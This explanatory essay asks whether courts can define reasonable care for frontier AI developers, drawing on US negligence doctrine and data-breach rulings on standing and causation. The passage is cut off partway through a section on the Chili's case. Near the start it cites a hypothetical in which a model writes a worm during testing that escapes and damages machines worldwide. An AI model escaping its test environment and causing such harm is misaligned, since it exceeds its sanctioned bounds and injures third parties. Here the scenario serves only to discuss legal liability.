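# Can courts define reasonable care for frontier AI developers? The evidence from data-breach litigation

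## What must someone prove to win a negligence suit?

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. In the United States it is mainly state law, and judges rather than legislatures have written most of it by deciding individual disputes. The same rules apply to drivers, shipping lines, software companies and frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone already owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. In one of their examples, a model writes a computer worm during a company's own tests, the worm escapes through a flaw in the test environment and damages machines around the world, and the company may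 be liable under existing law. The legal scholar Bryan Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts need no legislation to hear such claims. What reasonable care would consist of is much less clear. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models.

Courts have faced a similar problem for some twenty years in lawsuits over data breaches, meaning unauthorized access to stored personal or confidential data. In those suits too, lay jurors and generalist judges have to assess complicated software, a field in which, by Choi's account, long efforts to define "reasonable" practice have ended in sharp disagreement. The person who does the damage is often a criminal whom the victim cannot find, so the victim sues the company that failed to keep the criminal out. Someone hurt by a criminal's use of an AI model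 would be in much the same position. Data-breach losses are also spread thinly across many people, and security practice changes so quickly that a precaution can go from rare to routine while a case is pending. The comparison is imperfect because a company that loses data is itself a target of the crime, whereas an AI developer may have built the tool used to commit it. An AI accident may also injure people or damage equipment, harms that courts recognize far more readily than the theft of a file.

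### The four elements

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must prove four things: duty, breach of duty, causation and harm. The plaintiff must prove them by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not, according to the U.S. federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*. Suppose a driver looks down at a phone, fails to see a pedestrian on a crosswalk and breaks the pedestrian's leg.

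Duty is a legal obligation to take care toward the person who got hurt, and the judge decides whether it existed. A driver clearly owes this duty to a pedestrian. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), requires drivers to use reasonable care and keep a lookout for pedestrians. In harder cases the judge decides whether a duty applies to a whole category of conduct and leaves the facts of the particular case to the jury. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024) collect the state's decisions on this point. A judge may exempt a category only for clear reasons of public policy, after weighing factors such as how foreseeable the harm is, how closely the conduct connects to it, what burden a duty would impose and whether insurance is available. The economic loss rule, which bars many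 negligence claims for purely financial loss, is one such exemption. California courts also hold that a defendant generally owes no duty to protect people from someone else's conduct, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the offender, as a university has with its students.

A defendant breaches its duty by failing to use reasonable care, and the jury normally decides whether that happened. Under Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a law firm's copy of the state's official instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The test is objective, and Choi points out that a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver face the same standard. A judge takes the question from the jury only when reasonable people could not disagree about the answer.

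Causation has two parts. The pedestrian must usually show that the leg would not have broken but for the driver's carelessness. If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck so late that an attentive driver would have hit them too, the claim fails. (California's instruction is worded differently and requires the negligence to have been a "substantial factor" in the harm.) The harm must also be of a general type that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Lawyers call this proximate cause, and Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* assigns it to the fact finder, usually the jury. An unexpected event between the carelessness and the injury can prevent the carelessness from being a proximate cause. A third person's crime sometimes does this, but it may not if the defendant should have foreseen it.

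To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must prove harm as well as carelessness. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing may get a ticket but is not liable for negligence. Courts most readily compensate bodily injury, such as a broken leg, and property damage. The judge decides whether a type of loss counts at all, and the jury sets the sum. A plaintiff in federal court must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury traceable to the defendant.

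### How a court judges care

Courts have seldom set a standard more precise than the conduct of a reasonably prudent person in like circumstances. A California appeals court explained in a 2018 decision, quoted by the Judicial Council of California, that ordinary care in one case might be negligence in another. Because the standard is so general, jurors decide both what happened and what the defendant should have done, although in theory the judge formulates the standard and the jury applies it. Jurors normally return a verdict without reasons, and the next jury, with another defendant, decides both questions anew.

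The best-known attempt at a more precise test of reasonable care came from a shipping accident. On January 4, 1944, a string of barges broke loose in New York Harbor, and one of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody noticed the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), federal appeals judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had itself been careless and so had to bear part of the loss. He found no general rule in the earlier cases and proposed weighing three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B is less than P multiplied by L.

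Lawyers call this the Hand formula, and it applies to any precaution with a price. Suppose a company could install a security control for $300,000 a year that would cut the yearly chance of a data breach from 3% to 1%, and a breach would do $20 million of harm. The control would reduce the expected harm from $600,000 a year (3% of $20 million) to $200,000. It would therefore prevent $400,000 of expected harm for $300,000, so omitting it would be negligent. P here is the reduction in probability, two percentage points, because the control lowers the risk without removing it. The $20 million covers everyone's losses, including those of customers, and a company that counted only its own might well decide against the control.

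The answer depends on the estimates. If an expert persuaded the jury that the control would have cut the chance only to 1.6%, it would have prevented $280,000 of expected harm, and a reasonable company could have gone without it. Few companies know such probabilities to within half a percentage point. Hand himself claimed little for the algebra and ruled only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had some excuse for being absent. A torts casebook on H2O, an online library of open casebooks, describes the case as famous among scholars but unremarkable to experienced practitioners, and includes a question for students about when, if ever, a jury should see the formula. Jurors can weigh similar considerations without it. In a suit over unsafe property, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025)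 allows them to consider where the property is and how likely it was that someone would enter it as the plaintiff did.

Custom, meaning what firms in an industry usually do, is easier to prove than a probability. The leading case is *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), in which two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. With working radios, their crews would have heard a forecast of worsening weather and could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as four other tows did. The only sets aboard belonged to the crews and were out of order. Just one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner had done what most of its competitors did. Hand still held the tugs liable. In the passage lawyers remember, he wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in taking up new equipment, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required" (reprinted in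 Whitney, *Case brief*).

The case itself went less far than that passage. Hand found no settled custom, since some tugs had radios and some did not, and it is easier to condemn a practice that part of the industry has already abandoned. Custom remains strong evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as a powerful sign of negligence. A firm that keeps up with established practice is usually safer from liability, and Choi thinks a reasonable AI developer would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few others use. For doctors and lawyers, custom is the standard itself, so they are liable only for departing from it. Choi argues that this version might suit AI better while methods are still changing fast. It would also give up the power Hand claimed for courts to find that a whole industry is behind.

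Sometimes a legislature has already written the rule. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court borrows a statute or regulation as the standard of care, and a defendant who violated it is presumptively negligent. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025) sets out four conditions:

- The defendant violated the law.
- The violation caused the injury.
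- The injury is of the kind that the law was meant to prevent.
- The victim belongs to the group that the law was meant to protect.

The jury normally decides the first two elements and the judge the last two. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian meets all four. An excuse can rebut the presumption of negligence. Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, gives the possible example of a driver taking a badly injured person to hospital who slows down at the light and goes through it sounding the horn. A defendant who obeyed every applicable law may still have been careless. Where no statute fits, jurors must settle for themselves the "unformulated standard" of reasonable conduct, a phrase the Judicial Council of California quotes from the state's supreme court.

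Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care, so nobody has to define reasonable care. Courts apply it to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they add that courts are hesitant to add new activities. Product liability, the law on defective goods, is also partly strict, and it is unsettled whether an AI model is a "product". Unless courts or legislatures extend strict liability to AI, most claims against AI developers will probably involve an argument about reasonable care.

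### The stages of a lawsuit

That argument takes place only if the case lasts long enough. A suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury and how the defendant caused it. The defendant often answers with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint, even if true, does not support a claim. According to the Nebraska Supreme Court's *civil actions*, a guide to that state's procedure, the defendant is arguing that some legal principle bars the plaintiff from succeeding. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true. A judge might rule at this point that companies owe a duty of care to the people whose data they hold, or that a plaintiff who alleges years of unpatched software has described a plausible breach of duty. Neither ruling is a finding that the company was careless.

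If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery. The plaintiff sees for the first time what the company knew and what it chose not to buy. Discovery is costly and produces no ruling on whether the company took reasonable care. In a suit on behalf of a large group, the judge must also decide on class certification, which lets a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of the whole group. The main question is whether the members' claims are alike enough to try together. This decision can matter more than any other in the case, because certification combines thousands of claims too small to bring individually, which gives the company a strong reason to settle.

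Summary judgment is the first point at which a judge can rule on reasonable care based on the evidence. Under *Rule 56* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge may decide without a trial only if there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact". Reasonable people can usually disagree about whether a precaution was necessary, so judges tend to leave breach of duty to the jury. A judge who denies summary judgment has decided only that there is a question for trial.

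At trial, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but only for that defendant and those facts. If both sides waive a jury, the judge decides instead and has to explain the findings, which gives later courts more explanation to draw on. Either side can then appeal. Both of Hand's opinions came from appeals in maritime cases that a judge had decided without a jury, which is partly why they contain so much reasoning about care.

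Few civil cases now reach trial. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4%, reached trial, including 1,182 before juries, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. In 1990 the share was 4.3%. The 2025 share was lowered by the end of mass litigation over military earplugs in the federal district of northern Florida, which Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025) covered. That district closed 149,260 cases that year, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C*, but without it the share would still be below 0.7%. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* reports a trial rate of 0.7% for motor vehicle injury suits between citizens of different states and 1.8% for a residual class of "other torts" between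 such parties. The median wait from filing to a civil trial was 33.1 months in the year to March 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *National Judicial Caseload Profile*.

Judges dismissed some of the missing cases, plaintiffs dropped others, and much of the rest settled. The parties can agree on a payment at any stage, judges encourage them to, and the agreement ends the suit without a ruling on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues count this among the main limits of the tort system, which handles civil wrongs such as negligence, because most viable claims settle before judgment and judges get few chances to make new law. The rulings judges do write come largely from the early stages of a suit, especially the motion to dismiss, when the judge has only the plaintiff's account of what the company did.

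## Did courts count stolen data as a harm?

In data-breach suits, the rulings at that early stage have mostly been about harm. A person whose Social Security number was stolen may lose money soon, years later or never, and often has only a letter from the company to show a judge when they sue. Federal appeals courts have disagreed for about fifteen years over whether such a person has suffered an injury, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question in a data-breach case.

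Plaintiffs often have to show harm twice, as the law professors Solove and Citron (2018) explain in *Risk and Anxiety*. They must first show it to get standing, a requirement that the Supreme Court derives from Article III of the US Constitution. The injury must be concrete, actual or imminent, traceable to the defendant, and something a court can remedy. If a plaintiff lacks standing, the court has no power to hear the case. Plaintiffs must then show harm again as an element of negligence, or the court must reject the claim. They can in principle avoid the federal standing test by suing in state court, but the Class Action Fairness Act lets a defendant move a class action to federal court if the claims exceed $5 million and at least one class member lives in a different state from a defendant.

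A court can find that a data-breach plaintiff has standing and still dismiss the suit. In August 2017 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for a group of Midwestern states and Arkansas, held that a customer of the broker Scottrade had standing after intruders got into the company's database. But it upheld the dismissal because the complaint did not support a claim, as the law firm Hunton reported in *Eighth Circuit Finds Article III Standing Yet Affirms Dismissal*. *Standing Found but Negligence Fails* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) describes a similar ruling by a federal judge in Michigan in May 2026, in a suit against a staffing company.

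### Risk, precautions and anxiety

In one study of 230 data-breach suits from 2004 to 2014, plaintiffs made more than 86 different legal claims. Solove and Citron find that these claims rely on three theories of harm.

The most common theory of harm is that a data breach raises a person's risk of identity theft or fraud. Most courts have called this speculation. After thieves accessed the financial data of 96,000 customers of the shoe retailer DSW, the judge saw only a possibility of harm "at some unidentified point in the indefinite future". Another judge reasoned that the plaintiffs' credit records and bank accounts looked the same as before the data breach. In a case about stolen backup tapes, the judge thought one could only guess whether the thieves had the skill or desire to use them.

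Plaintiffs also claim the money and time they spend protecting themselves, for example on credit monitoring. These losses have already happened, but many courts have counted them as harm only if they also counted the risk that prompted them. The remaining theory is anxiety about what the thieves might do, which judges have often dismissed in a sentence or two.

Lawyers had a practical reason to base suits on these theories rather than on actual fraud. Meal, who teaches cybersecurity litigation at two law schools, explains in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In* that few people suffer a financial loss they can trace to a particular cyberattack. A suit limited to those people would leave out nearly everyone whose data the hackers took, and the judge would have to examine each loss separately, which makes class certification almost impossible. Every class member can claim the same injury if that injury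 is a shared risk or loss of privacy.

### How the courts split

The United States has twelve regional federal appeals courts, called circuits, whose rulings bind only the federal trial courts in their own regions. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, took the strict view in *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011). A hacker had broken into the systems of Ceridian, a payroll company, and might have reached the records of about 27,000 employees at 1,900 firms. Nobody knew whether the hacker had read or copied anything. The judges held that the employees had no standing, because their fears depended on "entirely speculative, future actions of an unknown third-party". Neither their emotional distress nor the money they had spent on protection gave them standing. The judges added that the employees feared only financial loss, which a court could compensate if it happened.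 Other courts adopted the same working rule, that there is no injury unless the data is misused.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case, gave this rule the Supreme Court's apparent support. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights workers had challenged a law that expanded government surveillance. They regularly spoke with people abroad whom the government might be watching, and some flew overseas to avoid using the telephone. The Court held that they lacked standing because they could not show that surveillance of them was under way or "certainly impending". The program was secret, so they could not have shown this until Edward Snowden's leaks a few months later. Their travel costs did not count either, because people cannot create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm that may not be coming. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a "substantial risk" of harm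 would sometimes be enough, but it did not explain when. Trial judges repeatedly cited *Clapper* when dismissing data-breach cases.

The Seventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Remijas v. Neiman Marcus* (2015). Malware at the department store chain had exposed about 350,000 payment cards, and the company knew of fraud on 9,200 of them. The court let customers sue even if they had no fraudulent charges. In *Clapper*, the plaintiffs could not show that the government had collected their calls, but here the card data had clearly been stolen, and the judges presumed that hackers steal card numbers to use them. They took Neiman Marcus's offer of free credit monitoring as a further sign that the risk was real. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits also accepted an increased risk of identity theft as an injury.

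The Supreme Court had a chance to clear this up in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a search engine for information about people, and its profile of Thomas Robins wrongly described him as a wealthy married professional with children. Robins, who was looking for work, sued under a federal credit-reporting statute, saying the errors made him seem overqualified and unwilling to move. The Court said that an injury must be "concrete" even when a statute gives people a right to sue. Intangible harms, and even a risk of harm, could qualify if they closely resembled harms for which courts had traditionally allowed lawsuits. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Robins had such an injury. Solove and Citron think the opinion left lower courts more confused because it did not explain how a concrete risk relates to the substantial risk mentioned in *Clapper*.

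In August 2017, the Eighth Circuit ruled on a suit over card data stolen from the grocery company SuperValu. It denied standing to the 15 named plaintiffs who had seen no fraud and granted it to the sixteenth, who had found one fraudulent charge. The trial judge had dismissed all 16 plaintiffs' claims and called that charge an "isolated single instance", according to the law firm Fenwick in *Eighth Circuit Holds Data Breach Plaintiffs Must Allege Actual Injury*.

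The Supreme Court's current test comes from *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked thousands of people's files with a misleading alert that their names matched those on a government list of suspected terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the files of 1,853 members of the class to outside businesses. The Court held that these people had suffered something close to defamation and could sue. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had kept the alerts in its own files. The Court also held that a risk of future harm does not support a claim for damages unless the risk itself causes a separate concrete harm.

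Defendants in data-breach suits took *TransUnion* as a strong defense, because most stolen records resemble the 6,332 files that had caused no visible harm. Plaintiffs could still compare the loss of their data to an old privacy wrong, or present their distress and protective spending as the separate harm. The Third Circuit accepted the second argument in *Clemens v. ExecuPharm* (2022), where a ransomware gang had posted a former employee's data on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software and where criminals trade stolen information. The ruling limited the same court's earlier decision in *Reilly* to cases with weaker signs of danger.

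### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, whether courts counted stolen data as a harm depended largely on what the thieves had done with it. A plaintiff with a fraudulent charge that clearly came from the breach could sue almost anywhere. A plaintiff whose data was for sale on the dark web could sue in several circuits. Courts disagreed about cases where hackers had the data but nobody had seen it since. If someone had merely got into a system where the data was stored, plaintiffs usually lost.

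The Fourth Circuit drew these distinctions in October 2025 in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*. Hackers had taken nearly 3 million driver's license numbers from the insurer in spring 2022. Four people sued, alleging that the hackers had exploited a quoting tool on its website that filled in a person's license number when someone entered publicly available details. Two of the four had found their numbers on the dark web. Richardson (2025), writing for a unanimous panel, held that those two could seek damages because the listing resembled the traditional wrong of publicizing private facts. The other two could not, because their numbers had gone no further than the hackers.

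All four failed on the risk of future identity theft. The court required a risk above at least 33% and imminent harm. In *Remijas*, by comparison, the known fraud had reached about 2.6% of the exposed cards, although more could have followed. Emotional distress and time spent checking accounts did not count either. Here the court applied *Clapper*'s rule that plaintiffs may not "manufacture standing", as the law firm Baird Holm noted in *An Update as to Standing in Data Breach Class Actions* (2025).

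Meal criticizes the part of the ruling that favored the plaintiffs. People show their driver's licenses to hotel clerks and bartenders, so he considers the number hardly private. He also finds it inconsistent that the judges treated a dark-web listing as a disclosure to the public, yet thought it unrealistic to assume that any identity thief would soon buy a particular number. The Seventh Circuit had rejected standing in a nearly identical case in 2023. Elephant asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the parties settled and the Court dismissed the petition, according to Mealey's in *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026). The circuits therefore still disagree.

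In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, held in *Black v. IEC Group* that disclosure to a much smaller audience was itself a concrete injury, even though nobody alleged identity theft or financial loss. An employee of AmeriBen, a company that administers health plans, had mistakenly emailed other members a spreadsheet of names, medical providers, dates of service and bills. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026) report in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* that the judges compared the disclosure to a breach of confidence and also relied on AmeriBen's promises of privacy and the federal health-privacy statute. The ruling may not extend to less sensitive data. It also does not settle the common case in which investigators know that a hacker entered a system but cannot tell which files the hacker took.

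In June 2026, by contrast, the First Circuit denied standing to a patient of a Puerto Rico hospital that had suffered a ransomware attack. She had found that someone had opened a cellphone account in her name. The judges agreed that this was an injury, but they ruled that she had not plausibly connected it to the attack, as Inside Class Actions reported in *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026).

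The Eighth Circuit's main rulings on harm still date from 2017. Its February 2026 data-breach decision concerned a health center's claim to federal immunity, according to *ARCare Bid for Federal Cyber Immunity Rejected on Appeal* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Trial judges in the region have reached different results under the 2017 rulings. A Missouri judge let patients of the hospital system Ascension proceed with negligence claims over a breach affecting more than 5 million people (*Ascension Health Patients Advance Lawsuit Over 2024 Data Breach*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). A Nebraska judge allowed one woman's negligence claim against the prescription-benefits company Sav-Rx and held that the other plaintiffs had no standing. The outcome depended on whether data had actually been misused, according to *Sav-Rx Stuck With One Claim in Class Suit Over 2023 Data Breach* (Bloomberg Law, 2026).

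Maatman and Riley's *DMCAR Trend #6* describes two 2025 trial-court rulings that show how much depends on what plaintiffs allege. In *Teague v. AGC America*, a federal judge in northern Georgia found a substantial risk of future harm, considering both the plaintiff's allegation that criminals had already misused his data and the fact that such information cannot be changed. In *Dougherty v. Bojangles' Restaurants*, a federal judge in North Carolina dismissed a suit by nine former employees. Eight alleged no misuse and relied on harms such as the threat of a sale on the dark web, extra spam calls and time spent on precautions. The ninth had fraudulent charges on a debit card but did not claim to have ever given Bojangles the card number.

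In April 2026, the Georgia court that decided *Teague* also dismissed a suit over a cryptocurrency ATM operator's loss of about 26,000 people's data, including driver's license numbers, because the risk of identity theft was speculative, according to the law firm Orrick in *Court rules 'speculative' identity theft risk insufficient for standing* (2026).

State courts have not provided an easy way around these rulings. The federal standing test does not bind them, but many apply a similar one. In *Petta v. Christie Business Holdings* (2025), an intruder had access to one of an Illinois medical provider's email accounts for about a month, apparently trying to intercept a payment. The provider warned a patient that the account "MAY" have contained her Social Security number. Someone had also used her phone number and city in a loan application under another name. The Illinois Supreme Court held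 that an increased risk of harm is not enough for a suit seeking money, as Maatman, Donoho and Schaller explain in *Illinois Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal Of Data Breach Class Action*. It found no apparent link between the loan application and the intrusion, since the phone number and city were public.

In November 2025, a Wisconsin appeals court also rejected a suit based on future risk, according to Mealey's in *Wis. Appeals Court* (2025). The Bojangles dispute moved to North Carolina's Business Court. By June 2026, the company was again arguing there that its workers had shown no harm, Law360 reported in *Bojangles Workers Didn't Plead Data Hack Harm, Court Told*.

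### How many suits ended on harm

In *Privacy as Pretense*, Muhawe and Bashir (2023) made the first attempt to measure how standing affects privacy litigation. They coded judges' opinions in federal privacy cases from 2000 to 2020 and found that close to 60% of the cases were dismissed for lack of standing. The sample includes many kinds of privacy suit, such as those over unwanted phone calls, so this is not a dismissal rate for data breaches. The sample also excludes suits that settled before a judge wrote an opinion, and it ends before *TransUnion*, which gave defendants a further argument.

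*Data Protection in Disarray* (Haley 2020) studied data protection in 217 federal decisions and concluded that judges often dismissed suits in which the plaintiffs had shown more harm than federal courts usually require. One error Haley identifies is that judges tended to examine the particular pieces of information a company lost and find each too trivial to count as a harm. Whether these are errors depends on how much risk the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show, and Meal would regard many of these dismissals as correct.

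### Should a risk count as harm?

Solove and Citron argue that courts already compensate both anxiety and risk outside data-breach cases. Their evidence on anxiety is strong. Most states let people sue over the publication of their private affairs and recover damages for distress without proving financial loss. The former wrestler Hulk Hogan won $115 million in compensatory damages from the website Gawker for posting a sex video of him. Solove and Citron ask why embarrassment over a video should be worth so much when anxiety over a stolen Social Security number is worth nothing. One possible answer is that the video had already reached the public, while many data-breach plaintiffs fear an exposure that may not happen.

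Solove and Citron argue that courts can assess risk, since the companies in these suits analyze it themselves when making major security decisions. The employees in *Reilly* had compared themselves to people who may sue over toxic exposure or a defective medical implant before any illness appears. The Third Circuit replied that in those cases the damage was already in the body and only its later course was unknown.

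Meal would set the bar higher than the Fourth Circuit did. He reads the Supreme Court's decisions to mean that a future injury counts only if it is more likely than not to happen, and soon. Compensating people for risk also has a practical problem. Suppose a breach exposes a million people, and 3% of them will eventually lose $1,000 each. The expected loss is $30 a person. If a court awards everyone $30 now, 970,000 people receive money for a loss that never comes, and the other 30,000 receive $30 for a $1,000 loss. It would be more accurate to wait and compensate the 30,000.

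Waiting makes the connection to the data breach harder to prove. The First Circuit counted a possible gap of four years against the hospital patient. Standing thresholds also conflict with the Hand formula. When a jury asks how much the company should have spent on prevention, the formula would treat the whole $30 million as the injury. But under a standing threshold of 33%, let alone 50%, none of the million people would have standing, because each faces only a 3% risk. The objection to paying for losses that may never come concerns who should receive money and how much, which a court could decide at the end of a case. Under standing doctrine, courts consider it at the beginning, before anyone has asked whether the company was careless.

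### What happens to the question of care

A federal court that finds no standing cannot judge the defendant's conduct. Solove and Citron write that most data-breach suits contain evidence of a failure to use reasonable care, but that most have not been decided on fault. When a suit is dismissed for lack of harm, no judge or jury tests their assessment. *Reilly* ended without a finding on Ceridian's security. Haley considers this a loss to the law as well as to the victims, since federal courts have missed the chance to develop a solid body of rules on data protection.

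A ruling for the plaintiffs on harm does not by itself define reasonable care. In *Black*, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether AmeriBen had breached any duty. Baird Holm notes that many data-breach class actions settle before discovery.

Judge Richardson opened his opinion in *Holmes* by observing that some companies leak personal data of their own accord while others are "plundered despite their best efforts". The difference is whether the company took reasonable care. The first plaintiffs sued Elephant in July 2022, and the case settled almost four years later. By then two courts had ruled on whether the plaintiffs had been harmed, but neither had considered whether Elephant took reasonable care.

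## Could victims trace their losses to one company's data breach?

Some plaintiffs can show a harm that any court would recognize, such as a credit account that a stranger opened in their name, but they must still connect it to the company they are suing. This is seldom difficult after a car accident, because the driver and the pedestrian were in the same place at the same time. But a thief who uses a stolen Social Security number rarely leaves a sign of where it came from, and dozens of organizations may have stored the same number.

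To prove factual causation in a data-breach suit, the plaintiff must show that reasonable care would have kept the intruders from getting the data, and that the loss would not have happened if they had not got it. Both must be more likely than not. The company's records can help prove why the intrusion succeeded, but proving where an identity thief got a number usually depends on evidence from someone who has not been caught.

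The loss must also pass the foreseeability test of proximate cause. A company's argument that the criminal, and not the company, caused the loss is weak when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the company's conduct careless. A company that leaves its server room unlocked should expect a burglar to come in and use or sell the records. If the burglar ran over a cyclist while driving away, the cyclist would probably have no claim against the company, because the danger to cyclists is not what makes it careless to leave a server room unlocked.

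### Timing and matching data

The Ninth Circuit issued an early appeals ruling on these questions in *Stollenwerk v. Tri-West Health Care Alliance* (2007). In December 2002, burglars took servers that held the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of Tri-West's customers. Six weeks later, someone began fraudulently opening credit accounts in the name of one customer, Mark Brandt, at companies such as Sears and Home Depot. The trial judge granted summary judgment to Tri-West, but the appeals court reversed that ruling on Brandt's claim.

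The judges warned that timing alone is often not enough. Brandt also had a logical connection, since the servers held the kind of information needed to open a credit account. He shredded his mail and did not send personal details over the internet. A thief had taken his wallet at least five years before the burglary, but no fraud had followed in that time. From all this, a jury could reasonably conclude that the burglary had led to the fraud. The judges added in a footnote that under Arizona law a stranger's crime does not necessarily relieve a careless defendant of liability. They did not find that Tri-West had caused Brandt's losses, and the decision is not binding precedent.

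The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, accepted a looser connection in a case about two unencrypted laptops. Thieves stole the laptops, which held the records of about 1.2 million people, from AvMed, a Florida health insurer, in December 2009. Fraudsters opened bank accounts in Juana Curry's name ten months later and a brokerage account in William Moore's name after fourteen months. Wilson (2012), in *Resnick v. AvMed, Inc*, wrote for the majority that plaintiffs must allege a link beyond "time and sequence". He found one in the allegation that the fraudsters had used the same sensitive information that was on the laptops. A plausible account is enough at the motion to dismiss, but he doubted that a complaint with fewer facts would have survived.

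Judge Pryor dissented. He wrote that everyone agreed the fraudsters had used the plaintiffs' information, and the dispute was over where they got it. Many businesses and government bodies hold the same names and numbers, and Curry's habit of shredding her mail was no evidence of how carefully they kept their copies. This is a serious objection to the reasoning in both cases, because a match between the stolen data and the fraud rules out only sources that never held the data, and a Social Security number is on file almost everywhere.

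A mismatch between the stolen data and the reported fraud is much stronger evidence, and it usually helps the company. In September 2011 a thief broke into a car in San Antonio belonging to an employee of SAIC, a government contractor, and took the GPS unit, the stereo and some backup tapes. The tapes held medical records of 4.7 million people in the US military's health program. Six plaintiffs reported fraud. Boasberg (2014), in *In re Science Applications International Corp. (SAIC) Backup Tape Data Theft Litigation*, dismissed five of them. They complained only about misuse of their existing cards and bank accounts, and the tapes held no card or account numbers. Their lawyer suggested that a thief could have used the names and phone numbers to trick people into revealing the rest, but none of the five alleged that this had happened.

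Boasberg also noted that about 3.3% of Americans suffer identity theft each year. At that rate, about 155,000 of 4.7 million people would be victims each year even without a data breach. He let the sixth plaintiff, Robert Curtis, go ahead. Lenders had thanked Curtis for loan applications he never made, and an applicant would need a name, address, birth date and Social Security number, all of which were on the tapes. Maatman and Riley report that the claim of the former Bojangles' employee with fraudulent debit-card charges failed in 2025 for the same reason as those of Boasberg's five plaintiffs.

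### When the odds defeat every victim

A plaintiff can lose even when the stolen data match the data used in the fraud. Suppose hackers steal a woman's Social Security number from five companies, and a fraudster then uses it to take $5,000 from her. With no evidence favoring one company over another, each is 20% likely to be the source. She sues all five and proves that all five were careless, and one of them certainly caused her loss. She still loses every claim, because she must show that a particular company was more than 50% likely to be the source.

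Further evidence helps her only if it singles out one company. If the fraudster also needed her driver's license number, and only two of the five companies had stored it, each of the two is 50% likely to be the source, and she still loses because neither is more likely than not to be responsible. A careless company therefore becomes less likely to be held liable as other companies lose the same data.

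The same rule can defeat the claims of a large group of victims when there is only one data breach. Suppose that a breach exposes 100,000 people and raises their yearly risk of identity theft from 3% to 4%. Each year, 4,000 of them now have their identities stolen instead of 3,000, so the breach caused 1,000 of the 4,000 thefts. Without better evidence, each victim can show only a 25% chance that the breach caused the theft, so none of them can prove causation and the company pays nothing.

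If the data breach more than doubles the risk of theft, the company pays too much. Each theft is then more likely than not to have come from the breach, so the company owes compensation to all the victims, including those who would have been victims anyway. The table assumes that each theft causes a $1,000 loss and that every victim sues.

| Yearly risk after the data breach | Thefts | Thefts the data breach caused | Chance that any one theft came from it | Company pays | Harm it caused |
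|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | $0 | $1 million |
| 6% | 6,000 | 3,000 | 50% | $0 | $3 million |
| 7% | 7,000 | 4,000 | 57% | $7 million | $4 million |

Figures for the increase in risk are hard to find and even harder to apply to a particular breach. The SAIC plaintiffs alleged that data-breach victims are 9.5 times as likely as the average person to suffer identity theft, which would mean that the breaches cause about 89% of the identity thefts among those victims. But the 9.5 figure described data-breach victims in general, and Boasberg thought it likely that nobody had ever read the stolen SAIC tapes, since the theft was crude and there was no sign of widespread harm.

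### The Chili's case

In the suit against Brinker International, which owns the Chili's restaurant chain, the customers' expert estimated that a card data breach typically costs a person about $38 out of pocket. For the 4.5 million cards that the hackers may have taken, the total would be $171 million. No one would sue alone for $38, so suits over losses this small depend on class certification. To certify a class that seeks money, the judge must find that the questions its members share predominate over those that differ from one member to the next.

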